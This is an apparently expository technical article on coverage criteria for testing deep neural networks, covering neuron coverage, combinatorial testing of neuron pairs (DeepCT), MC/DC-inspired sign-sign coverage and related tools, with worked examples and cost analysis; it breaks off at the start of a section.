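# Testing combinations of neurons in deep neural networks, and the cost of isolating one neuron's influence

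## Neural networks, test coverage and two methods borrowed from software testing

Testing a deep neural network means running it on chosen inputs and comparing its answers with the correct ones. Nobody can try every possible input, so testers need a way to tell whether the inputs they chose are varied enough. One way is to use a coverage criterion, which lists internal states of the network, such as "this neuron is on", and measures the share of them that the tests have produced. Software engineers have long judged tests of ordinary programs similarly, by the share of statements or branches that the tests execute. Researchers began to adapt the idea to neural networks in 2017, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the subject.

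The first coverage criterion for neural networks applied to neurons one at a time. Later criteria apply to several neurons together, and much of their design comes from two older software testing techniques, combinatorial testing and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

### What a network computes

A feedforward network is a sequence of layers. The first layer holds the input, for instance the pixel values of an image, and the last layer holds one number for each possible answer. The network's answer is the label with the largest number. The hidden layers in between consist of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, which training has set, and adds a constant, its bias. For neuron *l* of layer *k*, the result is the pre-activation *u*:

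$$u_{k,l} = b_{k,l} + \sum_{h} w_{k-1,h,l}\, v_{k-1,h}$$

Here *v* stands for the outputs of the previous layer. The neuron then applies an activation function to *u* to get its own output *v*. The most common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is on if its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern lists which neurons are on and off for a given input.

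Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to work by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and all biases are zero. The three neurons of the first hidden layer compute 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. For the input (0, 1), their pre-activations are 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into outputs of 1, 0 and 1. In the second hidden layer, the pre-activations are 3, −2 and 8, and the outputs are 3, 0 and 8. In both layers the first and third neurons are on and the second is off.

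For all inputs with the same activation pattern, each ReLU does the same thing, either copying its value or outputting zero, so the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. All the network's complexity comes from switching between patterns. A network with only 52 neurons could have up to 2⁵² patterns (about 4.5 quadrillion), although some may be unreachable. Running one test per pattern is therefore infeasible for all but tiny networks.

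### Coverage as a stopping rule

A test suite is the set of inputs that a tester runs. A test target is one thing that a criterion requires the suite to bring about, and the coverage score is the share of targets reached. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, write it for a set of targets R and a test suite T as

$$M(R,T) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in R : \text{some test in } T \text{ reaches } \alpha\}|}{|R|}$$

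A "test" in this definition may be a single input or a pair of inputs. Criteria about influence need pairs, because they compare two runs of the network.

Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, point out that a tester has to decide which cases to run and when to stop. A coverage goal such as "execute 90% of the branches" gives testers a stopping point, but reaching it doesn't show that the program is correct. A test can execute a faulty line without exposing the fault, so the three researchers treat high coverage as necessary but not sufficient for assurance. The link between coverage and assurance is weaker still for neural networks. Guo and colleagues list the relation between structural coverage and the actual aims of testing among the field's open problems.

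A tester also needs to know when an answer is wrong, and asking people to label every new image costs too much. Sun and colleagues use adversarial examples as a stand-in for faults. They start from a correctly labelled input and look for a second input, within a small distance of the first, that the network labels differently. Such a small change should not alter the correct answer, so they count the changed label as a failure. Much of the literature on coverage follows this practice, and the "bugs" it reports are often adversarial examples. The method can only find errors close to inputs that are already labelled, and the count depends on how much distance the tester allows.

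### Neuron coverage and its weakness

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed the first coverage criterion for neural networks in *DeepXplore*. They had measured ordinary code coverage on fifteen networks and found it useless, because ten random inputs executed every line of the Python code in every case. All inputs pass through the same arithmetic, and what the network has learned is stored in its weights. They therefore measured neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output rises above a threshold *t* for at least one test.

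The tool DeepXplore, named after its paper, picks a neuron that no test has yet activated and computes how the neuron's output would respond to a change in each pixel. It then changes the image step by step to raise that output. At the same time, it tries to make one network's answer differ from those of other networks trained for the same task, and it reports the differences as likely errors.

To support the measure, Pei and colleagues compared pairs of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on LeNet-5, a small image classifier with 268 neurons by their count. One image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit had about 74 active neurons in common, and two images of different digits only about 46, so different kinds of input seem to use different neurons. But the score climbs fast, since two images of different digits together activate some 121 neurons,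 or 45% of the network.

Other researchers soon judged the criterion too easy. Odena and Goodfellow, in *TensorFuzz* (2018), cite a finding that 25 random MNIST images bring a digit classifier close to 100% coverage. Sekhon and Fleming, in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), reached 100% on LeNet-1, the smallest of the LeNet networks, with only two inputs. They kept finding inputs that made the network misbehave long after that, so full coverage is no use as a rule for when to stop testing.

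How easily inputs cover neurons depends on the threshold, though. With the threshold at zero, any positive output counts. Pei and colleagues also ran a stricter version in which they rescaled each layer's outputs to lie between 0 and 1 and set the threshold at 0.75. In that version, ten random inputs covered at most 34% of the neurons in any network, and at most 1.5% in each of three large ImageNet classifiers. Even the complete MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three LeNet networks.

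Sekhon and Fleming report that ten random images cover an average of 30.5% of neurons across three LeNets at a threshold of zero. This is hard to reconcile with their own remark that most images activate all the neurons of LeNet-1. DeepXplore reports values of 32.7%, 33.1% and 25.7% at a threshold of 0.75, and their mean is exactly 30.5%. The figure therefore probably belongs to that stricter threshold.

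A higher threshold makes the targets harder to meet, but each target still concerns a single neuron. Pei and colleagues defended this by citing research in which neurons tend to extract features independently of one another, but their own example shows why that may not be enough. They imagine a classifier that distinguishes faces from cars, has one neuron for "nose" and another for "red", and mistakes a clown for a car. (They add that real neurons do not always match features so neatly.) A photograph of a red car covers the "red" neuron and an ordinary face covers the "nose" neuron, so both neurons are covered even though no test has shown the network a red nose.

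The same point follows more generally from the formula for *u*. Each neuron responds to a weighted sum over the whole previous layer, so its response depends on which neurons in that layer are active together and how strongly. Sekhon and Fleming therefore argue that a criterion should cover combinations within a layer as well as the effect of one layer on the next. To address the same weakness, the tool described in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) also records how many tests reach each target, because almost every test exercises almost every neuron and behaviour varies with the output values.

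### Combinatorial testing

Long before neural networks became common, programmers found that a program with many settings could work for each value of each setting and still fail when two particular values occurred together. For example, Wallace and Kuhn examined a bug report about a medical ventilator that could fail when the altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute, although neither condition was a problem alone.

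Testing every combination is impractical for any sizeable program, but it may also be unnecessary. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) found that combinations of relatively few conditions caused the failures it studied, across several kinds of software. If no fault needs more than *n* parameters to trigger it, a suite that contains every combination of values for every *n* parameters is nearly as good as an exhaustive one. NIST, the US standards institute, has continued this work. Its *Our Research Program* reports that failures in medical devices involved one to four variables, and that no failure in thousands of reports from different fields needed more than six.

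The technique that follows from this is t-way testing. The tester chooses a small number *t* and tries to cover every setting of every group of *t* parameters. With *n* parameters of *v* values each, the number of targets is

$$\binom{n}{t} \times v^t$$

An example from Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker uses four on/off parameters, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with *t* = 2. There are six pairs of parameters with four possible settings each, which makes 24 targets. A small test suite in the example covers 19 of them, or 79%. It never turns *a* and *b* on together, so it could not reveal a fault that occurs only when both are on. The four tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111 give this result.

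Five tests (0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110) cover every setting of every pair, while testing all combinations takes 16. Five are enough because each test covers six pairs at once. The reduction grows quickly with the number of parameters. A hundred on/off parameters have about 10³⁰ combinations but only 19,800 pair settings, and a single test covers 4,950 of those.

Ma and colleagues applied the idea to neurons in their DeepCT criteria, treating the neurons of a layer as the parameters. This assumes that a neuron can be treated as a variable with a small set of discrete values, the kind for which Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo made their argument. A neuron's output is a real number, so reducing it to on or off loses information. It also assumes that a network's mistakes depend on only a few neurons. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo's evidence comes from conventional software, and this assumption may not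 hold for a network, where every pre-activation may add up contributions from a whole layer.

### MC/DC: showing that one condition matters

Combinatorial testing makes sure that certain values occur together, but it doesn't show that any of them affected the outcome. In program code, a decision is a true-or-false expression that determines what the program does next, and conditions are the simpler true-or-false parts that make it up. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition affects the decision independently of the others.

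Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4), for which four tests are enough:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 isolate the condition a > 3. The other two conditions have the same values in both tests, but the decision changes, so a > 3 must cause the change. Tests 3 and 4 isolate b = 0 in the same way, and tests 1 and 4 isolate c ≠ 4.

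Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy weaker criteria, since every condition and the decision take both values. But all three conditions change between those two tests, so it is impossible to tell which one caused the decision to change.

The criterion has legal weight in aviation. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), explains that DO-178B, the main document developers used to obtain US approval for airborne software, made MC/DC an objective only for level A software, the most critical class. A safety assessment of the aircraft system determines which software belongs to that class. DO-178C replaced the document in 2011 and kept MC/DC for the most critical software. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, describes an industry survey in which many developers called the requirement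 difficult to meet and exorbitantly expensive. For cars, Huang and colleagues mention a suggestion by Salay and Czarnecki that neural coverage criteria could correspond to the industry's safety levels much as statement coverage and MC/DC do for ordinary code.

### Why a neuron is harder to isolate than a condition

To get from test 3 to test 2, a tester changes *a* from 0 to 5 and leaves *b* and *c* alone. The tester can usually set each of the program's parameters separately and directly. But a tester who works with a neural network's inputs can change a hidden neuron's value only by changing the input, which also affects the other neurons in its layer.

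The small network of Sun and colleagues shows the difficulty. At the input (0, 1), its first hidden layer outputs 1, 0 and 1. Suppose a tester wants to raise the first neuron's output without changing the other two. Increasing x₁ by 0.1 gives 1.4, 0 and 0.9, and increasing x₂ by 0.1 gives 1.1, 0 and 1.1, so either change also affects the third neuron. Only an equal increase in both inputs works. For example, (0.1, 1.1) gives 1.5, 0 and 1. The third neuron stays the same because it depends on the difference between the inputs. The second neuron's pre-activation changes, but the neuron is off, so ReLU keeps its output at 0.

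With three neurons, a tester can find that direction by inspection. The digit classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained have between 21 and 99 neurons in each hidden layer, and every other neuron that is on adds another value to keep constant. The pixels must also stay within their permitted range, and the altered image should still look like a digit. Sun and colleagues' adaptation of MC/DC, sign-sign coverage, therefore requires only that the other neurons in the layer stay on or off as they were, though their output values may change. Two ordinary test images rarely meet even this requirement, because many conditions usually change at once, as they do between tests 1 and 2.

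## Combinations of neurons within one layer: the DeepCT criteria

Combinatorial testing avoids the problem of isolating a neuron because it only requires certain on/off states to occur together in at least one test. *DeepCT* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2019) applied the technique to the neurons of a single layer. "CT" stands for combinatorial testing and also alludes to computed tomography, which images the body slice by slice, because DeepCT examines a network layer by layer.

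Ma and colleagues look for interactions between neurons in the same layer because these neurons jointly determine what happens in the next layer, even though they have no connections to one another in a feedforward network. The DeepCT criteria record which states of these neurons occurred together, but don't measure their effect on the next layer.

### Three scores for a layer

A t-way combination is a set of *t* neurons from one layer. Each neuron is either on or off, so the combination has 2^t possible settings, and each test covers exactly one of them. Let Θ be the set of all t-way combinations in the layer, and let *c*(θ) be the number of settings of combination θ that the test suite covers.

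Sparse coverage is the share of combinations for which the suite covers every setting:

$$\text{Sparse} = \frac{|\{\theta \in \Theta : c(\theta) = 2^t\}|}{|\Theta|}$$

Dense coverage is the share of all settings that the suite covers:

$$\text{Dense} = \frac{\sum_{\theta \in \Theta} c(\theta)}{2^t\,|\Theta|}$$

Finally, (p,t)-completeness is the share of combinations for which the suite covers at least a fraction *p* of the settings:

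$$(p,t)\text{-completeness} = \frac{|\{\theta \in \Theta : c(\theta)/2^t \ge p\}|}{|\Theta|}$$

Ma and colleagues illustrate the scores with a layer of four neurons and four tests, where 1 means on:

| Test | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There are six pairs, with 24 settings in all. Neurons n₁ and n₃ have the same state in every test, and so do n₂ and n₄, so those two pairs show only two of their four settings, both off and both on. The other four pairs show all four settings. Sparse coverage is 4 out of 6, or 66.6%. Dense coverage is 20 out of 24, or 83.3%. Every pair shows at least half of its settings, so (0.5, 2)-completeness is 100%. At *p* = 1 the score is 66.6%, because (1, t)-completeness is the same as sparse coverage.

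Dense coverage and completeness come from ordinary software testing. In the example of Kuhn and colleagues, the four tests have a dense coverage of 79% but a sparse coverage of 33%, because the tests cover all four settings for just two of the six pairs.

Dense coverage can look fairly good after very little testing, because a single test puts every pair into one of its four settings and so gives pairs a score of 25%. Sparse coverage stays at zero until at least four tests have run. For pairs, dense coverage is the average of the completeness scores at *p* = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which in the example are 100%, 100%, 66.6% and 66.6%.

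### How DeepCT generates tests

A tester can use the criteria to score an existing test suite, but DeepCT also uses them to decide which test to make next. The tester supplies the network, a set of seed images that it classifies correctly, a value of *t* and one of the criteria. The program sets up a table of all the t-way settings in the network and then does the following for each seed:

1. Starting with the first hidden layer, it lists the settings in that layer that still lack a test.
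2. It picks one of them at random and turns it into a set of linear constraints. A linear program then looks for the input that meets the constraints with the smallest change to the seed, where the size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel.
3. It runs the new input through the network and crosses off every setting that the input covers, including those it wasn't aiming at. It stores the input as an adversarial example if the network's answer has changed, and as a passed test otherwise.
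4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty or time runs out. Then it moves on to the next layer, where the earlier tests will already have covered some of the settings.

Ma and colleagues use a linear program from Sun and colleagues that works only for activation functions like ReLU. They point out that other ways of generating inputs, such as guided random search, could replace it.

In the loop in an earlier version of the paper, *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the program also crosses off the chosen setting if the solver fails to reach it. In the 2019 version such a setting stays on the list, so without the time limit the program could go on forever trying to reach a setting that no input can produce.

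### The experiment on two digit classifiers

Ma and colleagues tried DeepCT on two MNIST classifiers that Sun and colleagues had trained. One had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons, and the other had layers of 84, 42, 64, 42 and 84. Both classified about 97.5% of the MNIST test images correctly.

Ma and colleagues first tested random noise by making 10,000 copies of each of 1,000 correctly classified images and changing every pixel by a random amount of up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise produced an adversarial example for 194 images on the smaller network and 178 on the larger one. The two groups shared 106 images, so together they contained 266 different images. They excluded these, drew 50 seeds at random from the remaining 734, and ran DeepCT on them with *t* = 2. The table gives averages over the 50 seeds. Each DeepCT row includes the tests from the rows above it, and the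 coverage scores pool the pairs from all hidden layers.

| Network | Method | Tests | Sparse coverage | Dense coverage | Adversarial share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-32-64 | Random | 10,000 | 2.28% | 34.95% | 0% |
| | DeepCT, layer 1 | 4,073 | 60.27% | 81.56% | 0.29% |
| | DeepCT, layer 2 | 6,768 | 76.94% | 91.98% | 2.17% |
| | DeepCT, layer 3 | 8,032 | 93.62% | 98.23% | 9.91% |
| 84-42-64-42-84 | Random | 10,000 | 1.18% | 32.56% | 0% |
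| | DeepCT, layer 1 | 8,547 | 46.96% | 75.10% | 1.87% |
| | DeepCT, layer 2 | 11,573 | 68.91% | 87.52% | 3.53% |
| | DeepCT, layer 3 | 13,129 | 97.15% | 99.05% | 8.84% |
| | DeepCT, layer 4 | 13,217 | 97.41% | 99.11% | 9.35% |
| | DeepCT, layer 5 | 13,351 | 97.81% | 99.21% | 9.98% |

The random tests barely changed the activation patterns. A dense coverage of 34.95% means the average pair showed 1.4 of its four settings over 10,000 tests, and a single test already guarantees one. Random changes to 784 pixels mostly cancel out in a neuron's weighted sum. If a first-layer neuron has weights of equal size *w*, and we ignore the limits on pixel values, a typical random test shifts its pre-activation by about 2.4*w*. Changing each pixel by 0.15 in whichever direction adds to the shift would move it by almost 118*w*, and a linear program can find such changes.

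DeepCT found adversarial examples within the 0.15 limit for all 50 seeds on both networks. Random testing found none, but this is weaker evidence against it than it appears, because Ma and colleagues deliberately kept only the images for which random testing had failed. In the 2018 version, they explain that when noise can fool a network on an image, it often does so many times, so including such images would have inflated the share of adversarial examples.

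That is a sensible reason, but a bigger problem is that the experiment compares the solver's directed search with random noise. The solver might have found just as many adversarial examples by targeting single neurons, or an ordinary adversarial attack might have done so without targeting neurons at all. Ma and colleagues tested neither alternative, so their results don't show that covering pairs was what helped.

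Most of the adversarial examples appeared late in testing. If the adversarial share is cumulative, like the number of tests, the smaller network's first-layer tests included about 12 adversarial examples among 4,073. The tests that DeepCT added for the third layer included about 650 among 1,264, or roughly half. Ma and colleagues suggest that some layers may need more intensive testing than others. The order of the layers may also explain part of the difference, because by the third layer there remained only the settings that thousands of earlier tests had missed, and these probably required larger changes to the image.

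DeepCT also reports coverage separately for each seed. The suite that reached 93.62% on the smaller network consisted of about 8,000 altered copies of one image. A tester can therefore cover nearly all pairs in a network using variations of a single digit.

Both networks were very small, with 160 and 316 hidden neurons, and Ma and colleagues only tried *t* = 2. The 2018 version suggests that the results may confirm for neural networks Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo's finding that combinations of a few conditions expose most software faults. They probably can't confirm this, because we don't know what single neurons or triples would have found for the same seeds. In *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) call the approach promising if it can overcome two limitations, the restriction to pairs and poor scaling to large networks. The restriction to pairs applies only to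 the experiment, as the definitions work for any *t*.

### How the cost grows

The formula for t-way testing also gives the number of settings in a layer if each neuron is treated as a parameter with two values. The table compares a layer of 64 neurons with one of 4,096, a common width in language models.

| Neurons | Pairs | Pair settings | Triples | Triple settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,016 | 8,064 | 41,664 | 333,312 |
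| 4,096 | 8,386,560 | 33.5 million | 11.4 billion | 91.6 billion |

For a fixed *t*, the count is a polynomial of degree *t* in the number of neurons, *n*. Making the layer 64 times as wide multiplies the number of pairs by about 64² and the number of triples by about 64³. Growth is exponential only if *t* increases with the layer's width. When *t* equals *n*, the settings are the 2ⁿ activation patterns of the whole layer.

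Some papers call the cost exponential without this qualification. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, do so, and exclude t-way coverage from their study of language models as a result. But their own formula for the amount of computation is

$$|S| \times t \times \sum_i \binom{n_i}{t}$$

where |S| is the number of tests and *nᵢ* the number of neurons in layer *i*. For any fixed *t* this is polynomial. At *t* = 2 it is of the same order as the cost of NLC, a criterion based on the covariances between neurons, which Ren and colleagues kept in the study.

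Measuring pair coverage is actually cheap, because one matrix multiplication does most of the work. Let *A* be a matrix with a row for each of *N* tests and a column for each neuron, containing 1 where the neuron is on and 0 where it is off. The product *G* = *A*ᵀ*A* gives, for each pair of neurons *i* and *j*, the number of tests in which both are on. If neuron *i* is on in *sᵢ* tests altogether, the other three counts follow by subtraction:

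- *i* on and *j* off: *sᵢ* − *Gᵢⱼ*
- *i* off and *j* on: *sⱼ* − *Gᵢⱼ*
- both off: *N* − *sᵢ* − *sⱼ* + *Gᵢⱼ*

The suite covers a setting if the setting's count is above zero. In the example with four neurons, each neuron is on in two tests. Neurons n₁ and n₂ are on together once, so all four counts equal 1. Neurons n₁ and n₃ are on together twice, so the two mixed settings each have a count of 2 − 2 = 0.

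With 10,000 tests and 4,096 neurons, the multiplication takes about 168 billion steps. Running the same tests through a single fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons takes just as many, so a tester with enough computing power to run the network usually has enough to measure its pair coverage. At one bit per setting, the layer's coverage table for pairs takes about 4 megabytes. The table for triples takes about 11 gigabytes, and the same method needs a separate matrix product for each of the 4,096 neurons.

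### Why DeepCT needed thousands of tests

Generating the tests is a different problem from measuring their coverage. Suppose first that a tester could switch every neuron on and off at will. The tester would then need a covering array, which is a table of tests that includes every setting of every group of *t* parameters. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the exact minimum for pairs of on/off parameters, which several mathematicians, including Katona and the team of Kleitman and Spencer, worked out independently. For *n* parameters it is the smallest *N* for which

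$$\binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil} \ge n$$

A layer of 64 neurons needs ten tests, since nine are enough for at most 56 neurons and ten for up to 126. A layer of 4,096 neurons needs only sixteen, since fifteen are enough for at most 3,003 and sixteen for up to 6,435.

A simple construction shows why so few tests are enough. Out of ten tests, one has all the neurons off, and each neuron is on in a different set of five of the other nine. Any two of these sets overlap, because two separate sets of five would need ten tests, so some test has both neurons on. The sets are different but equally large, so each contains a test that the other lacks, which covers the two cases where only one of the neurons is on. The five tests that cover all pairs of four parameters (0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110) are built the same way.

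No such general formula exists for triples, although an inequality in the survey implies that 64 neurons need at least 20 tests. Lawrence and colleagues note that for any fixed *t*, the minimum number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters.

DeepCT, by contrast, generated an average of 4,073 tests for the 64 neurons in the smaller network's first layer. Every test produces 2,016 pair settings in that layer, but the layer has only 8,064 possible settings, so the average test added fewer than two new ones. The main reason is probably that the linear program makes the smallest change that reaches its target, so most of the other neurons stay as they were for the seed and the test mostly repeats settings already covered. In the ten-test suite, each neuron is on in a different set of five tests, and small changes to one image can't be expected to produce that much variation.

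Some settings may also be unreachable. In the small network of Sun and colleagues, the three neurons in the first hidden layer compute 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. Suppose the inputs are pixel values and so can't be negative. The second neuron is then always off. The third is on only if x₂ is greater than x₁, and then the first is on too, so the third can never be on while the first is off. That leaves 7 of the 12 pair settings. Dense coverage therefore can't exceed 58.3%, and sparse coverage is zero however many tests the tester runs.

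Even when every pair setting is reachable, some triple settings may not be. If the inputs of this network could be negative, all 12 pair settings would be reachable, but the three neurons couldn't all be on together. For −2x₂ to be positive, x₂ must be negative, and for −x₁ + x₂ to be positive, x₁ must be less than x₂. Both inputs are then negative, so 4x₁ + x₂ is negative too.

DeepCT covered over 98% of the pair settings in the two MNIST networks, so fewer than 2% can have been unreachable. But when a score is low, a tester usually can't tell whether the missing settings are impossible or the solver failed to find them. Ma and colleagues also doubted that the solver would scale to networks of practical size.

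### Covering combinations of inputs instead

A tester can also apply combinatorial testing to things they can set directly. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) do this with input features in their tool CIT4DNN. They train a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and another rebuilds the image from the list. For MNIST the list has nine numbers, which together capture features such as a digit's slant and stroke thickness.

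CIT4DNN divides the range of each number into intervals of equal probability, 20 in most of the experiments, and computes a covering array in which the intervals are the parameter values. For each row of the array, it picks a point within that row's intervals, and the second network turns this point into an image. The tester can also restrict the points to a chosen distance from the centre of the distribution to get common or rare images. The resulting images cover every feasible t-way setting by construction.

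Covering arrays grow slowly when the parameters are free. With nine numbers and *t* = 3 there are up to 672,000 settings, and CIT4DNN covered the feasible ones with 14,658 images. For SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the list has 30 numbers and there are up to 32.5 million settings, 48 times as many, but CIT4DNN needed only about twice as many images (29,702). Random sampling from the same autoencoders took between 3.3 and 7.2 times as many images as CIT4DNN to reach full coverage on the five datasets. For very rare images, random sampling hadn't reached full coverage after an hour.

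Dola and colleagues count a fault when two networks trained on the same data give different answers. About 5% of the common MNIST images and 20% of the rare ones revealed a fault, but rarity made no difference on a dataset from a driving simulator. Some rare digits may be hard to read, in which case the disagreement isn't clearly a fault. They compare the covering array with random sampling on test counts, coverage and time, but not on faults, so we can't tell whether the covering array finds more faults per image. Full coverage of the autoencoder's numbers also doesn't imply anything about which neurons are on together in the network under test.

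A person may not be able to interpret the numbers in an autoencoder's list either. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the tester choose named changes to the input, such as blur, contrast and scale, each with a few levels of severity. Three kinds of change with six levels each (including "none") give 216 combinations. One has no change, 15 have one kind of change, 75 have two and 125 have all three. TestifAI measures the network's accuracy for all 91 combinations with at most two kinds of change, instead of building a covering array. It then trains a random forest, a standard statistical model, to predict the accuracy for the other 125.

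If the changes acted independently, multiplying the accuracies would be enough. A network that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate changes would be right about 50% of the time under all three. The random forest handles cases where the changes interact. On five image and language tasks, Arif and colleagues report an overall error below 7%, with at least 58% fewer runs of the network. The largest error was 0.109, for the region where all three changes were fairly strong. *TestifAI* acknowledges that the predictions may be inaccurate when three changes interact in a way that doesn't show up in pairs.

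Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, examined how well pairwise coverage finds failures by comparing it with the results of testing every combination. They gave models questions about images and tried all 400 combinations of 20 changes to the image and 20 changes to the wording. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under each change alone, the models got 29% and 26% wrong under at least one combination, so testing one change at a time would have missed these failures.

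Some other methods, however, found more of these questions than a pairwise covering array did. Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of the image change and the type and strength of the wording change as four parameters, for which a covering array needs 25 tests. On average, such arrays found 53% of the vulnerable questions for one model and 57% for the other, while 25 random combinations found about 43%. Trying the strongest changes first found 65% and 68%, and an order based on the failures of other models found about 80%. Wan and Wang explain that the failures occurred at particular values of all four parameters, and a test suite can cover every pair of values without including those combinations of four.

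## Pairs of neurons in adjacent layers: what sign-sign coverage shows

Sun and colleagues designed sign-sign (SS) coverage to test for the effects on the next layer that the DeepCT criteria leave out. To cover a pair made up of one neuron in a layer and one in the next, a tester needs two inputs between which both neurons switch, each turning on or off, while the other neurons in the first one's layer don't switch.

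Sun and colleagues proposed SS coverage and three related criteria in 2018 and revised them in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In the 2019 paper, they write that SS coverage provides evidence that the first neuron's sign change "independently affects" the second neuron. But in their example, a different neuron causes nearly all of the change in the second neuron.

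### Conditions, decisions and two kinds of change

Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision, and the neurons that feed into it from the previous layer as its conditions. The analogy rests on the pre-activation, which combines the outputs of a whole layer into one number, much as a decision in a program combines its conditions into one truth value. They also cite research suggesting that neurons in deeper layers represent more complex features of the input. A tester should therefore check how simple features affect complex ones, as well as whether each feature occurs. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still uses these definitions of condition and decision.

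A condition in a program can only change between true and false, but a neuron's value is a number, so Sun and colleagues define two kinds of change for neurons.

A neuron's sign is +1 if its pre-activation *u* equals its output *v*, meaning that ReLU has passed the value on unchanged, and −1 otherwise. A neuron has a sign change when its sign differs between two inputs. A pre-activation of exactly zero counts as on (+1) under this rule, although the more common rule counts it as off. The rule only suits ReLU. A sigmoid's output almost never equals its pre-activation, so sigmoid networks need a different rule.

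To define a value change, the tester supplies a value function, which takes the neuron's values for the two inputs and returns "true" if they differ significantly. The function might require the values to differ by at least some amount *d*, or one to be more than *d* times the other. Sun and colleagues require only that it be quick to compute.

### The four criteria

Each kind of change can apply to the condition neuron or to the decision neuron, which gives four criteria. The first word of each name refers to the condition neuron and the second to the decision neuron.

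| | Decision neuron changes sign | Decision neuron keeps its sign but changes value |
|---|---|---|
| Condition neuron changes sign, and no other neuron in its layer does | Sign-sign (SS) | Sign-value (SV) |
| Condition neuron changes value, and no neuron in its layer changes sign | Value-sign (VS) | Value-value (VV) |

SS coverage is the closest criterion to MC/DC. Two inputs can SS-cover a pair of single neurons only if their activation patterns in the earlier layer differ in exactly one neuron. They then cover every pair that consists of this neuron and a decision neuron that switches.

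Sun and colleagues added VS coverage because a decision neuron can change sign even when no neuron in the previous layer does. Small changes in the outputs of neurons that stay on can add up and move the decision neuron's weighted sum across zero. VS coverage requires every neuron in the earlier layer to keep its sign, which is meant to keep the overall change in that layer small.

SV coverage was added with adversarial examples in mind. The network's answer depends on the values in its last hidden layer, and a change too small for a person to notice can alter those values greatly without changing any neuron's sign there. VV coverage is for cases where neither neuron changes sign but the decision neuron's value changes significantly. Huang and colleagues similarly say that value changes compensate for cases where requiring a sign change is too restrictive.

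For a given pair of single neurons, two inputs can satisfy at most one of the four criteria. If two or more neurons in the earlier layer change sign between the inputs, the inputs satisfy none of the criteria.

In 2018, VS and VV coverage were called distance-sign and distance-value coverage, and the first half of each definition concerned the distance between the outputs of the whole earlier layer. Covering one pair therefore covered every other pair with the same decision neuron. The 2019 definitions single out a condition neuron, but in their experiments Sun and colleagues left that neuron's value function unspecified "to speed up the experiments", so in practice VV coverage still didn't distinguish one condition neuron from another.

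### The criteria on a small network

Sun and colleagues illustrate all four criteria on their small network with two inputs. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the neurons of its first hidden layer, whose pre-activations are 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. Let B₁, B₂ and B₃ be the neurons of the second. Writing *a* for the outputs of the first layer, the pre-activations of the second are

$$\begin{aligned} u(B_1) &= 2a_1 - 7a_2 + a_3 \\ u(B_2) &= 3a_1 + 6a_2 - 5a_3 \\ u(B_3) &= -a_1 + 4a_2 + 9a_3 \end{aligned}$$

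The table gives the pre-activations for the six inputs that they use.

| Input | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 8 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.9 | −1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

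The first two inputs illustrate SS coverage. Between them, A₁ goes from on to off, while A₂ stays on (its values, 0 and 2, both count as on) and A₃ stays off. B₁ falls from 0.8 to −14, so the two inputs SS-cover the pair A₁ and B₁. They also SS-cover A₁ and B₃, because B₃ goes from −0.4 to 8.

### SS coverage implies neuron coverage

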